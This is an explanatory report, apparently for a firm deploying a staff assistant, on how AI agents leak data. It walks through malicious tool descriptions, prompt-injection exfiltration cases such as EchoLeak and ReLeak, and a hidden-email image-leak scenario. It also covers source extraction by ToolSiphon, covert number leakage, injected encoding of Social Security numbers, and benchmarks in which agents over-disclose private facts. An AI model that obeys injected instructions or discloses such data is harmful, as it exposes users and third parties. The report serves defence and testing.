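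| What the tool was after | How often the agent chose the tool | What the agent passed on when it did |
|---|---|---|
| The user's current request | 92% | Almost the exact wording (similarity 0.99 out of 1) |
| The conversation so far | 89% | Most of the wording (similarity 0.85) |
| The user's other tools | 86% | 65% of their names, on average |

A list of tools may seem harmless, but it can show an attacker which systems a firm uses and which are worth attacking.

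The descriptions also worked on six models that the researchers had not used in training, which chose the malicious tool 56% to 85% of the time. In a more realistic test, Claude Code running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 20 tools available and chose the malicious one in only 22 of 100 cases. The simulated users in training had only three to five legitimate tools, and the researchers found that the attack weakened as that number grew. A 22% rate is still high for a tool that the agent might consider using many times a day.

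Four malicious-text detectors missed 97% to 100% of these descriptions. Jia and colleagues attribute this to the descriptions' plausible wording, since the detectors look for explicit commands or other suspicious language. A person reviewing the tool could easily miss them too.

The attack works only if somebody first installs the malicious tool. The researchers used a harmless stand-in that sent nothing onwards, and they measured only what the agent put into the call. But sending the data onwards would be easy for an attacker, because a tool's maker can do anything with data that reaches its server.

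### Known attacks and severity scores

Researchers found all of the product flaws below and demonstrated that they worked. The last column gives what is known about real attacks.

| Case | Made public | Route | Repair | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | June 2025 | Data in an address in the answer | Repaired before publication | None, according to Microsoft |
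| ForcedLeak, Salesforce | September 2025 | Image from an expired approved domain | Repaired | Only a demonstration reported |
| Superhuman | January 2026 | Image address leading to Google Forms | Repaired | Only a demonstration reported |
| Claude Cowork | January 2026 | Upload to Anthropic's own service | None mentioned by Willison | Only a demonstration reported |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | June 2026 | Image request relayed by Bing | Repaired | Only a demonstration reported |
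| Claude web fetch | July 2026 | Choice of nested links | Repaired | Only a demonstration reported |
| CoSnitch, consumer Copilot | August 2026 | Crafted link and altered memory | Repaired | Only a demonstration reported |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | December 2026 | Bing relay, saved files, code sandbox | Repaired between September and November | None known to Cato |

Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers did not reach sensitive user data through EchoLeak. This is stronger evidence than Cato's statement about ReLeak, because Microsoft runs the servers and can examine their records, while Cato can say only that it knows of no victims. Customers could not easily check either statement. A victim might notice only a slightly odd answer, so few people would have had a reason to report an attack.

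The severity scores are confusing, as SearchLeak shows. Microsoft rated it "critical", a label that The Next Web notes comes from Microsoft's own system. Its numerical scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* reports that Microsoft gave it 6.5 because the victim had to click, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 on the view that the victim had to do nothing.

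The CVSS formula reproduces both scores, and the disagreement can be explained entirely by whether the victim has to click something. Version 3.1 adds a figure for the damage to a figure for how easily an attacker can cause it, then rounds the total up to one decimal place. For a flaw that seriously exposes data but alters nothing, and that anyone can exploit over the internet without a login, the total is 7.48 if the victim doesn't have to act and 6.43 if she does. These round up to 7.5 and 6.5.

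Antipov reports that the score for ReLeak's code-sandbox flaw rose from 7.4 to 8.6, and the same choice may explain the change. The formula gives a higher score when a flaw in one component exposes another component's data. With that setting, a leak scores 7.4 if the victim has to act and 8.6 if not. Other combinations of settings can also produce a 7.4, so this is only a likely explanation.

A score of 8.6 is also the highest that CVSS 3.1 allows for a flaw that only exposes data. The "critical" band starts at 9.0, so a pure leak can't reach it, even if it exposes every file in a firm. UNU gives CoSnitch a score of 8.8. If that score uses the same version, whoever assigned it must have counted some other harm, perhaps the changes to Copilot's memory. Anyone who uses CVSS scores to prioritize flaws in a read-only agent should therefore expect even the worst leaks to rank below many flaws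 that let an attacker alter data.

### The staff assistant's outlets

The table applies the list to the assistant as the firm first set it up, with no restrictions on where its requests can go.

| Outlet | Is it open? | Who could receive the data |
|---|---|---|
| Web fetch, composed address | Yes | Whoever runs the site |
| Web fetch, choice of links | Yes | Whoever runs the site |
| Image in the answer | Yes, if the chat window loads outside images | Whoever runs the image's server |
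| Link in the answer | Yes, if the employee clicks it or pastes it where a preview loads | Whoever runs the linked site |
| Web search | Yes | The search company |
| Arguments to other tools | Not at present, because the firm runs the mail, calendar, file and HR servers | The maker of any outside tool that the firm adds |
| Approved domain that relays data | Not needed while every domain is open | Anyone who can receive data through an approved domain |
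| Saved file or code sandbox | No, because the assistant can't create files or run code | Nobody at present |

The image outlet is the easiest to miss because it does not correspond to any of the assistant's six tools. Suppose the firm removes web search and web fetch, and a fraudster then sends the employee in purchasing an email containing instructions for AI assistants, perhaps in tiny white text. When she asks for a summary of her unread mail, the assistant reads the fraudster's email, searches her mailbox for the supplier's name, and finds the price ceiling in her manager's message. It writes a normal summary and adds an image with the price in its web address. When her browser requests the image, it sends the price to the fraudster. The attack fails if the model ignores the instructions. It also depends on a display setting in the chat window that the person who approved the tools may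 never have seen.

The firm should therefore ask the chat window's supplier whether the window loads images from outside servers, and from which domains. It should ask the same about anywhere else the assistant's answers appear, such as a phone app or a daily email summary, because each may display images differently.

Some rows could change without a decision by the firm, because the supplier of the staff assistant could add features in an update. Copilot's saved-file and code-sandbox outlets came with new features of this kind. Finding flaws in such features is also becoming easier. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers used AI agents to write test cases, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next attempts. If an update lets the assistant save its hotel suggestions as a document, the firm will have to find out which servers open that document and whether they follow the links in it.

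## Measure what the agent's answers disclose

Even if the firm blocked every outside request, people would still copy and forward the assistant's answers. The employee in purchasing might ask for a briefing, skim it and email it to her supplier. The supplier would then have everything the assistant wrote, even though the assistant itself sent nothing. Answers are therefore another way for data to leave the firm. Since blocking them would make the assistant useless, the firm can only measure what they disclose.

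Researchers have built tests for three problems. An answer may contain more information than its recipient should get, a persistent user may be able to rebuild a whole source from many answers, and the wording of an answer may reveal a secret without stating it.

### Who may receive which fact

The manager told the employee the price ceiling so that she could negotiate, and it becomes a leak only if it reaches the supplier. A list of secret fields can't capture this difference. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, published in 2004, can. It holds that information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting in which somebody shared it. Five features describe a flow:

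| Feature | Appropriate flow | Leak |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The employee, using the assistant | The employee, using the assistant |
| Recipient | HR | The supplier |
| Subject | The employee | The employee |
| Type of information | A clinic appointment | A clinic appointment |
| Terms of transmission | In confidence, to arrange time off | None, as part of a briefing |

A benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) applies the theory by specifying a task and a recipient, then labeling each available fact as necessary or inappropriate for that recipient. It must measure both the inappropriate facts the agent discloses and the necessary facts it omits, because an agent could avoid all leaks by writing nothing, or avoid all omissions by copying out everything.

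Suppose the employee's briefing for the supplier should include the time of her visit, the order quantity and the delivery address, but not the price ceiling or her clinic appointment. If the assistant includes the time, the quantity and the price ceiling, it has supplied two of the three necessary facts and leaked one of the two it should have withheld.

### How leaks add up over many tasks

*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested models that store facts from a user's past conversations. Earlier benchmarks, such as PrivacyLens from 2024, typically gave a model one secret to keep and one fact to share. CIMemories uses ten invented people, with an average of 147 facts each about topics such as health, money and legal disputes. The model sees all of a person's facts and writes a message to someone such as a landlord or a loan officer. On average, a task requires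 sharing about 7 facts, and 84 would be inappropriate to share.

GPT-5 assigned these labels by judging each fact from three points of view taken from privacy surveys: strict, pragmatic and unconcerned. The researchers scored a fact only if it got the same label from all three, which limits the test to fairly clear cases. Another model then checked each message and counted a fact as revealed only if the message stated it in full.

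Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that the messages include. The violation score is the share of facts that the model reveals at least once where they are inappropriate, over five attempts at every task. If a model has a probability *p* of revealing a certain fact in each message, the probability that it does so at least once in *n* independent messages is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With 40 tasks and five attempts at each, *n* is 200, so even a 1% chance of a leak per message gives an 87% chance of at least one.

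GPT-5 had a completeness of 56.6% and a violation score of 25.1%, meaning that it leaked a quarter of the facts at least once, not that it leaked in a quarter of its messages. With one attempt per task, its violation score rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. GPT-4o had the lowest violation score, 14.8%, but also the lowest completeness, 44.0%. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the ranking is out of date, but a firm whose staff use an assistant daily should expect leaks to add up in the same way.

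The models often chose the right topic but disclosed too much about it. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it included 81.7% of the necessary financial facts but also leaked 14.3% of the inappropriate ones. In another test message, a model updating an HR benefits coordinator about a divorce included the court's case number. Telling GPT-5 to include only the absolute minimum reduced its violations, but also made its messages less complete because it wrote less.

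### Over-disclosure by agents with tools

CIMemories gave the model its facts directly, whereas the staff assistant has to search for them and may retrieve a whole email exchange. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents on 117 everyday requests in a simulated workspace with a calendar, a messenger, a to-do list and other apps. In one example, the user asks the agent to send a colleague the office supplies list, and the agent also includes personal shopping. On average, the agents leaked something inappropriate in 67.9% of scenarios.

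An agent can also achieve a low leakage rate by refusing to work. Goel and Gurevych therefore divide the leakage rate *L* by the share of tasks the agent attempted, which is 1 minus the refusal rate *R*:

leakage when engaged = *L* / (1 − *R*).

One model leaked in only 18.8% of scenarios but refused 41.9% of them, so it leaked in 32.4% of the scenarios it didn't refuse (18.8 / 58.1). An agent can be useful without leaking often. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything necessary in 81.2% of scenarios and leaked in 13.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything necessary in 96.6% but leaked in 98.3%. A firm that compared these two only on how well they completed tasks would have chosen Gemini.

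Of the 117 scenarios, 75 involved a vague request such as "summarise my list". Office workers often write like this, and a test that uses only carefully worded requests would miss the problem.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCIScope*, used newer models and 936 tasks across 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In one task, a recruiter asks for a candidate update to send to the hiring manager. The agent, running GPT-6 Astra, finds a background check while gathering material and includes it. The researchers ran each task five times on 12 combinations of a model and the agent software around it. Five of them show the range:

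| Model and agent software | Tasks with a leak in one run | Tasks with a leak in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 94.4% | 98.2% |

Claude Opus 5 leaked information in a higher share of tasks in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, by 11 percentage points. A firm therefore has to test the assistant as its staff will use it, rather than rely on a result for the model alone.

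The last column also shows that leaks depend heavily on the task. If Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had the same independent 32.5% chance of leaking in every run of every task, it would have leaked at least once on 86% of tasks, far more than the actual 46%. It must therefore leak nearly every time on some tasks and almost never on others. A firm with limited time would probably learn more from adding different tasks than from repeating the same few.

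The agents protected obviously sensitive numbers better than everyday details. On average, they leaked 17.1% of credit card details and 29.4% of US Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. The calendar had the highest average leakage rate of any source. The staff assistant may therefore be more likely to reveal where the employee is staying on Tuesday than a supplier's bank account number.

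Both benchmarks consist of cases chosen to be difficult. Goel and Gurevych used an automated search that favoured scenarios in which other agents completed the task and leaked, and they treat their rates as a ranking rather than an estimate of everyday leakage. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which a trial agent had leaked, so their rates need the same caution. But the requests are ordinary. One method of provoking a leak is to ask for a "self-contained" briefing, which any busy employee might do.

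A good result may not last if somebody retrains the model. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes a model that began to share irrelevant private details, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application, after it was fine-tuned (trained further) to be more helpful. The firm should repeat its test whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Rebuilding a source from ordinary questions

An agent may also disclose the contents of a source piece by piece. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolSiphon, a program that reconstructs the records behind an agent's tool by asking the agent questions and reading its final answers. ToolSiphon can't see the agent's tool calls or what the tools return.

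Two things make this harder than searching a database directly. The agent may choose a different tool, or it may shorten a detailed question to a search word such as "headache" and retrieve the same records again. ToolSiphon deals with both problems as follows:

1. It compares the public description of the target tool with descriptions of similar tools, and picks out phrases that fit only the target.
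2. It uses those phrases to write an ordinary request, such as a patient's question about symptoms.
3. It extracts names, identifiers and other specific details from the answer.
4. It copies some of these details word for word into the next request, which makes the agent more likely to include them in its search.
5. It repeats this process, moving on when a line of questions stops producing new details.

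The researchers tested ToolSiphon on six collections of 200 records each, including medical consultations, marketing emails and legal texts. The agent had ten tools, and ToolSiphon was limited to 200 questions per collection. It recovered 74.3% of the records on average when it was given rough descriptions of the agent's other tools, and 66.3% when it generated plausible descriptions instead.

Ordinary use also exposes many records. On the medical collection, 200 questions from an expert-level medical set recovered 41% of the records, and 1,000 recovered 53%. ToolSiphon recovered 82% with 200 questions. A high number of questions is therefore a poor warning sign, because someone copying the source may ask fewer than a busy colleague.

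Filters that check questions one at a time have a similar weakness, because the purpose of reasonable-looking questions is clear only from the sequence. Blocking words such as "copy" and "repeat" reduced recovery of the medical records only from 82% to 77%. Instructing the agent to reject extraction attempts reduced it to 58%.

With the number of questions fixed at 200, ToolSiphon's coverage fell gradually once a collection reached 700 records. It also did badly when other tools appeared to do the same job but held different data. With two such tools present, it recovered only 25% of the medical records.

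When Zang and colleagues divided the records into three membership levels and had the server check the questioner's level before each search, ToolSiphon recovered no records above its own level. It still recovered an average of 68.6% of the records it was allowed to see. Many tools may lack such checks. The researchers found no mention of permissions for particular records, fields or users in the documentation of 56.2% of 4,626 knowledge tools, although some may have controls that their documentation omits.

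For the staff assistant, the risk depends on whose account a tool uses. An employee who extracts her own mailbox gets messages she could already open. The risk is greater with a tool that runs on a service account, such as the HR statistics tool, because a series of questions could reveal facts from records she can't open.

### Secrets that the answer never states

Over-disclosure tests look for facts in the text of an answer. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether an attacker can work out a secret in the context from its effect on an answer, even if the answer doesn't mention it.

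They describe the attack as a "predicate inference game". A predicate is a statement about the context that is either true or false, such as "the secret is an even number". The game works like this:

1. The attacker practises on the same public model, using contexts with invented secrets, and learns which kinds of answers go with which secrets.
2. A challenger chooses a context that the attacker can't see.
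3. The attacker sends *k* harmless prompts and receives an answer to each.
4. The attacker guesses whether the predicate is true or false.

If *pᵢ* is the *i*th prompt and *rᵢ* the answer to it, the best guess is the value of *b* (1 for true, 0 for false) that maximises

*P*(*r₁* | *p₁*, *b*) × *P*(*r₂* | *p₂*, *b*) × … × *P*(*rₖ* | *pₖ*, *b*).

Each factor is the probability of getting that answer if *b* is correct. The attacker estimates these probabilities during practice, usually by training a small language model as a decoder. A slight difference in probability reveals little in one answer, but many answers together can show which *b* is correct.

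In the main experiment, the researchers gave eight commercial models a random number and told them never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number. The researchers also sent unrelated requests, such as one for 20 random two-digit numbers. The decoders used the answers to recover every two-digit secret tested on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The best result for four-digit secrets was 82%, from Claude Opus 4.6. The attacker inferred one digit at a time and included the digits found so far in the next request. For example, after inferring that a secret began with 73, the attacker asked for random numbers beginning with 73. Without this method, the best result for the same model was 44%.

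### Measuring the hidden leak in bits

Channel entropy measures how uncertain the attacker remains about the secret after reading the answers. There are 100 two-digit secrets from 00 to 99, so an attacker who has learned nothing faces log₂(100), or 6.64, bits of uncertainty. A perfect decoder brings this down to 0. To calculate the figure, the researchers took the probability that the decoder gave to each correct digit, converted it to bits with −log₂, averaged over the test secrets and added the results for the two digits. Raising 2 to the power of the channel entropy gives an equivalent number of equally likely secrets:

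| Model | Channel entropy, two-digit secrets | Equivalent number of equally likely secrets |
|---|---|---|
| No leakage | 6.64 bits | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 6.62 bits | 98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.09 bits | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.06 bits | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 bits | 1.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 still has 2.06 bits even though the attacker recovered every secret, because a decoder can rank the correct number first without being certain of it. The figures are also best cases for the attacker, because the researchers reported the most successful combination of prompt and decoder for each model, and a real attacker might choose a worse one.

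### Why a stricter instruction can leak more

Fairoze and colleagues propose that much of this leakage comes from suppression, which is a model's tendency to avoid a value it has been told to protect. They measure it as

suppression = 1 − (rate at which the model produces the secret / rate expected by chance).

Claude Opus 4.6 had a suppression of 0.63 for two-digit secrets, so it produced the secret at 37% of the chance rate. In 2,000 random two-digit numbers, each value should appear about 20 times, but a secret suppressed this much would appear about 7. Models don't choose numbers evenly even without a secret, which is one reason the attacker has to practise first.

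Suppression would explain a strange result. The researchers trained decoders on answers that models gave under one standard secrecy instruction, then tested them under other instructions. The table gives the share of digits that the decoders recovered from two-digit secrets, where guessing would get 10%:

| How the context protects the secret | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
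| Long formal confidentiality policy | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| Standard instruction | 43% | 42% | 70% |
| One short line asking for privacy | 5% | 17% | 69% |
| Entry in a confidential memory file | 4% | 8% | 66% |

For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the most forceful instruction produced the most leakage, presumably because the models avoided the secret more strongly. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the secret almost completely under every wording of the instruction, so the wording made little difference.

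The low figures may understate the leakage because the researchers did not retrain the decoders for each instruction. A decoder trained on the short instruction might find a signal that the existing one missed. This can't explain why recovery rose from 43% to 64% under the formal policy, since the decoder was no better suited to that wording. The test also used only ten different secrets, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

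Other evidence supports the explanation. When the researchers put several numbers in the context, the decoders recovered only the protected one better than chance. Models that suppressed the secret more also tended to leak more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight models. But the correlation mostly reflects a gap between models that leak and models that hardly leak. GPT-5.4 suppressed the secret slightly more than Claude Opus 4.6 but leaked less.

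The paper's abstract also states that more capable models leak more. The evidence for this is weaker, because one of the correlations supporting it is no longer statistically significant if either of two models is left out.

These results are a reason to keep passwords and codes out of the context, where no instruction can fully protect them. Secrecy instructions are still worth keeping, because a model without one might reveal a secret when asked directly.

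### Hidden leaks in ordinary writing

Few employees ask for lists of random numbers, and the researchers detected nothing about two-digit secrets in answers to their open-ended writing prompts. But they also tested 178 prompts from real users with a one-digit secret. After they removed every digit from Claude Opus 4.6's answers, a decoder could still identify the secret from the remaining wording 61% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

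They then tested whether an attacker could tell which personal facts were in the context. Claude Opus 4.6 received random selections of 15 facts about one person from CIMemories and wrote routine messages. For each fact, a trained decoder predicted whether it was in the context. Advantage is the share of facts correctly detected minus the share of false alarms. The decoder's advantage was 0.319, compared with 0.058 for a language model that searched the text for the facts.

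From one message about productivity at work, the decoder detected that the context mentioned two books on adoption, although the message did not mention adoption. A reader checking the message for leaks could have caught the inheritance dispute it openly described, but not the books.

The difference is smaller if the attacker needs to avoid false alarms. The decoder's score of 0.319 is the 63.8% of present facts it detected minus the 31.9% of absent facts for which it raised a false alarm. With false alarms held to the text-reading model's 2.4%, the decoder detected 14.0% of present facts, compared with the text-reading model's 8.2%. The test covered only one invented person, so it shows that such leaks can happen but gives little idea of how common they are.

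### The Social Security number experiment

Fairoze and colleagues also extracted nine-digit Social Security numbers from a personal assistant, this time using prompt injection. They planted an instruction to use as many exclamation marks as the number's first digit, then used a follow-up message to request the remaining digits in the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 revealed the first digit in 68 of 70 trials and all nine digits in 52. Gemini 3.1 Pro revealed the first digit in 62 trials and all nine in 29.

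This is evidence that an attacker can make a model encode a secret number to get it past a filter that looks for the number itself. It doesn't measure what leaks from harmless requests, because the attacker told the model to leak the number. The encoding wasn't always necessary, since Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote out the full number in 69 of the 70 trials while working out how to encode it.

### What the hidden attack requires

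To recover a number without prompt injection, the attacker must know its length, because the decoder produces a fixed number of digits. The context must also single out that number as one to protect, because a general request to be discreet gives the model no particular number to avoid. Finally, the attacker must know or guess which model the assistant uses, and be able to send the assistant repeated prompts while the number is in its context.

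The attacker pays for practice queries only once for each model and can then reuse the decoder against anyone who uses that model. At August 2026 prices, the full set of practice queries for two-digit secrets cost about $134 for Claude Opus 4.6. The method that recovered four-digit secrets cost about $5,000.

An employee is much better placed to do this than an outsider who receives one forwarded briefing from the staff assistant. If the assistant's standing instructions contained a four-digit door code and an order never to reveal it, any of the 400 staff could repeatedly ask the assistant for random numbers.

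### What network traffic reveals

An observer can learn something about a person's use of agents without seeing any answers. Encryption hides the content of internet traffic but not the size and timing of its packets. An agent that searches the web and then writes a summary produces a different traffic pattern from one that generates an image.

In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise 50 agents from these patterns. It identified the correct agent 86.7% of the time when all the traffic came from agents it had been trained on. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was 0.866 out of 1.

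The researchers then used a program to infer which of 12 broad occupational groups a person belonged to from the mix of agents that person used. For simulated users in occupations well suited to language models, the correct group was among the program's top three guesses 73.9% of the time. Three random guesses would succeed 25% of the time if all the groups were equally common. Accuracy fell to 58.9% when the simulation included all 923 occupations in the researchers' database. For 49 real people, it was 69.1%, based on which agents they preferred.

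This is a small risk for the staff assistant, because everyone at the firm uses the same one. Someone who recognised its traffic on a hotel network might learn that a guest works for the firm, but not what she does there. The risk would grow if the firm introduced specialised agents. Regular traffic to an agent for managing a long-term illness, for example, could reveal something about an employee's health even if nobody read the messages.

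### Tests for the staff assistant

| Test | Does the assistant need it? | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| Over-disclosure | Yes | Request drafts for different recipients and score necessary and inappropriate facts separately |
| Extraction by ordinary questions | Yes, for the HR tool and any other tool that uses a service account | Ask a chain of questions from an ordinary employee's account and record what can be rebuilt |
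| Hidden leakage | Only if the context must contain a named secret | Look for passwords and codes in the standing instructions and remove them |
| Traffic analysis | Not while everyone uses one assistant | Reconsider before introducing specialised agents |

The over-disclosure test should use a test employee whose mailbox and calendar contain invented facts, some of them next to the information that each task needs. For example, the supplier's address could appear in the same email thread as the price ceiling, and Tuesday's visit could follow a clinic appointment. Some requests should be vague, such as "write something I can send them about Tuesday", and others should ask for a complete, self-contained document.

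The firm should score the assistant's web searches and the web addresses it requests as well as its answers, because a detail such as "with prayer room" is harmless in the answer the employee receives but not in a query sent to a search company.

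## Check whether answers reveal protected group membership

An over-disclosure test checks for facts that someone wrote down, such as a clinic appointment. An answer can pass that test and still reveal that a person belongs to a protected group. This can happen in three ways. First, a record can nearly state membership, such as a disabled staff network's mailing list that includes a colleague's name. Second, several weak signals can add up, such as an alcohol-free dinner and an hour kept free every Friday. Third, counts from the HR tool can single out one person, even though each count describes a group.

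### Records that come close to stating it

The staff assistant can read several records of this kind. The purchasing employee's calendar may show Friday prayers, and her mailbox may hold messages that reveal which groups other people belong to. If the organiser of the disabled staff network once put every member's address in the "To" line of an invitation, everyone who received it has a list of members. She may have forgotten that message, but the assistant can find it in seconds if she asks which of her colleagues have a disability. An all-staff folder might also contain a catering list for the summer party, with kosher and halal meals next to people's names.

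The firm can look for these records with the test accounts it used to find salaries and passwords. It should search for the names of staff networks, religious festivals and clinics, and for phrases such as "reasonable adjustments", the British legal term for changes that help a disabled employee work. It should then ask the assistant directly who belongs to each protected group, because the assistant may combine records that no single search would bring together.

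Even a record like this doesn't prove group membership. A staff network may welcome supporters, and an employee with a clinic appointment may be taking her son. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the record turns up for group members than for other people, and on how common the group is.

### What one signal proves

Suppose 2% of the firm's 400 staff have some trait. A signal, such as a blocked-out hour every Friday, appears in the calendars of 60% of the people with the trait and 3% of everyone else. The expected numbers are:

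| | Have the trait | Don't have it |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 8 | 392 |
| Show the signal | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| Don't show it | 3.2 | 380.2 |

If the assistant flags everyone who shows the signal, it will be right about roughly 5 people and wrong about 12. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged person has the trait:

(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.03) = 0.012 / 0.0414 = 29%.

This is lower than most people would guess, because the odds start at only 2 to 98. The signal is 20 times as common among people with the trait as among people without it, so it raises the odds to 40 to 98.

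A second signal of equal strength multiplies the odds by 20 again, if it is independent of the first:

(2 / 98) × 20 × 20 = 8.2, or a probability of 89%.

Among the 400 staff, about 3 people with the trait would show both signals, and only about one firm in three would have a false match. The assistant would miss the other 5 people with the trait, but it would still expose the 3 it found.

Two signals are "independent" here if, both among people with the trait and among people without it, those who show one signal are no more likely than the rest to show the other. Real signals often fail this condition. For example, a calendar entry and a hotel booking for the same trip are effectively one signal. If 30% rather than 3% of the people wrongly flagged by the first signal also show the second, the probability rises only to 45%. A model that treats every clue as independent evidence will therefore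 be overconfident.

An agent affects this inference mainly by making the second signal easy to find. A colleague may notice by chance that someone keeps Fridays free, but is unlikely to search old emails for a dietary request. An agent can search for both in one task.

### Why a wrong label does harm

The single signal can harm the 12 people it wrongly flags. A manager who wrongly believes an employee has a chronic illness may pass her over for a demanding project, and the employee may never learn why. If she does, she can correct the mistake only by discussing her health.

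In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) simulated this problem in an agent that remembers past conversations. They took 300 profiles from US census survey data, each with 24 attributes, and had a language model play each person through 80 conversations with a support agent. In some runs, they told the simulated users not to state or confirm any attribute. Users with a disability then declined to discuss the subject 12 percentage points more often than users without one. After a refusal, the agent's next guess shifted towards disability by 21 points, so the refusal itself had become a sign of disability. Wrong guesses that users didn't correct tended to persist, because the agent repeated them in later conversations and stored them again.

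These users were simulated, so the exact figures may not carry over to people. In a pilot, eight human participants also mostly didn't correct the agent's assumptions. The staff assistant would have the same problem if its supplier gave it a memory.

### Clues in the assistant's drafts

A draft can give an outsider clues about a sensitive trait even when the assistant doesn't mention it. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *InferPriv*. They invented 10 people, gave each a memory of 27 everyday facts, and added three records pointing to one sensitive trait, such as type 1 diabetes, pregnancy, Judaism, Islam or low income. Five models then replied to routine requests about hotels, flights and meals. Another model read each reply and offered up to three guesses about the sender's private traits.

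The researchers scored only tasks that a model could complete without using the sensitive records. They also repeated each task without those records, and subtracted the cases in which the guesser named the trait anyway. The table gives the results when the instructions told the model not to overshare. Each task had five replies, and one revealing reply was enough to count:

| Model | A reply named the trait | The guesser inferred the trait |
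|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

Many of the clues came from the models' attempts to be helpful, such as requests for low-sodium meals, a return before sundown on Friday, or a small fridge for temperature-sensitive medicine. Huang and colleagues point out that, for the last request, asking whether the room had a fridge would have been enough.

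Removing the name of the trait from the records made almost no difference. GPT-6.1 Sol revealed just as much after "type 1 diabetes" was deleted from a tax record that still listed insulin and glucose monitors. A filter that strips diagnoses from the staff assistant's sources would probably fail for the same reason. More reasoning time didn't help much either. Without the privacy instruction, it reduced how often GPT-6.1 Sol named the trait from 18.1% to 4.9%, but the guesser's success rate fell only from 45.8% to 39.8%.

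The gap between the two columns arises partly because the researchers used a word list to decide whether a reply named a trait. The list for Judaism contained "Jewish" but not "kosher", so a reply that said the traveller keeps kosher counted as a clue, although most readers would take it as a statement that the traveller is Jewish. The guesser also had instructions to look for private traits, which a hotel clerk would not have. The figures measure what a curious recipient could learn from the most revealing of five drafts, so a typical message would reveal less.

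The firm can copy the design with its own test employee. It should ask for the same draft twice, once with the sensitive records in her mailbox and once without them, and have someone who hasn't seen the records guess their contents from each draft. If the guesses from the first draft are more accurate, that draft reveals information about the records. The same comparison works for the assistant's web searches.

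### Profiles built from public information

An employee could also ask the assistant to look up a colleague on the web. Staab and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models can infer a person's location, occupation and income from ordinary posts. The models mostly use clues that a skilled investigator would also notice, but at much lower cost.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that starts with a person's name and employer or university. It searches the web, discards results that seem irrelevant, and extracts facts from the remaining pages and photographs. It then uses those facts to write new searches, and looks for conclusions that no single page contains. The researchers ran it on 30 computer scientists who had consented, and checked every fact by hand. Three PhD students did the same job for comparison:

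| Who built the profile | Facts per person | Facts correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent using GPT-4o | 70 | 92.4% | 5 minutes |
| Agent using GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79.2% | 14 minutes |
| Agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93.1% | 21 minutes |
| PhD students | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |

In a second test, 30 volunteers from varied occupations checked their own profiles. The agent, using GPT-4.1, found 68 facts about each in 6 minutes on average, and the volunteers confirmed 92.3% of them. The paper's abstract gives over 90% accuracy in under 10 minutes for less than $3, but the price is for a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took about 21 minutes per person.

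The overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well the agent identified protected traits, because many of the facts concerned publications, awards and online accounts. In the category combining name, ethnicity, sex and age, accuracy ranged from 59% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 90% with GPT-4.1. For personality, values and beliefs, it ranged from 21% with GPT-4.1 to 100% with GPT-4o. The agent rarely found anything about health. A firm therefore can't conclude from this study that an agent would correctly identify a colleague's religion or disability, though the agent might well guess.

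The study does show how harmless posts can reveal private information when combined. One volunteer had a public account about restaurants. The agent used the times and places of the posts to work out the volunteer's weekly journey between two cities and the location of the family home, and it estimated the volunteer's wealth from the prices. The volunteer confirmed all of this. The same method could detect weekly visits to a mosque or a dialysis clinic.

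### Profiles built from advertisements

The advertisements a person sees carry information about them, even if they write nothing, because advertising systems choose what to show each person. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, tested how much of this information a model could recover. They used about 435,000 advertisements that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers. The volunteers had answered a questionnaire about themselves and installed a browser plug-in that recorded the advertisements.

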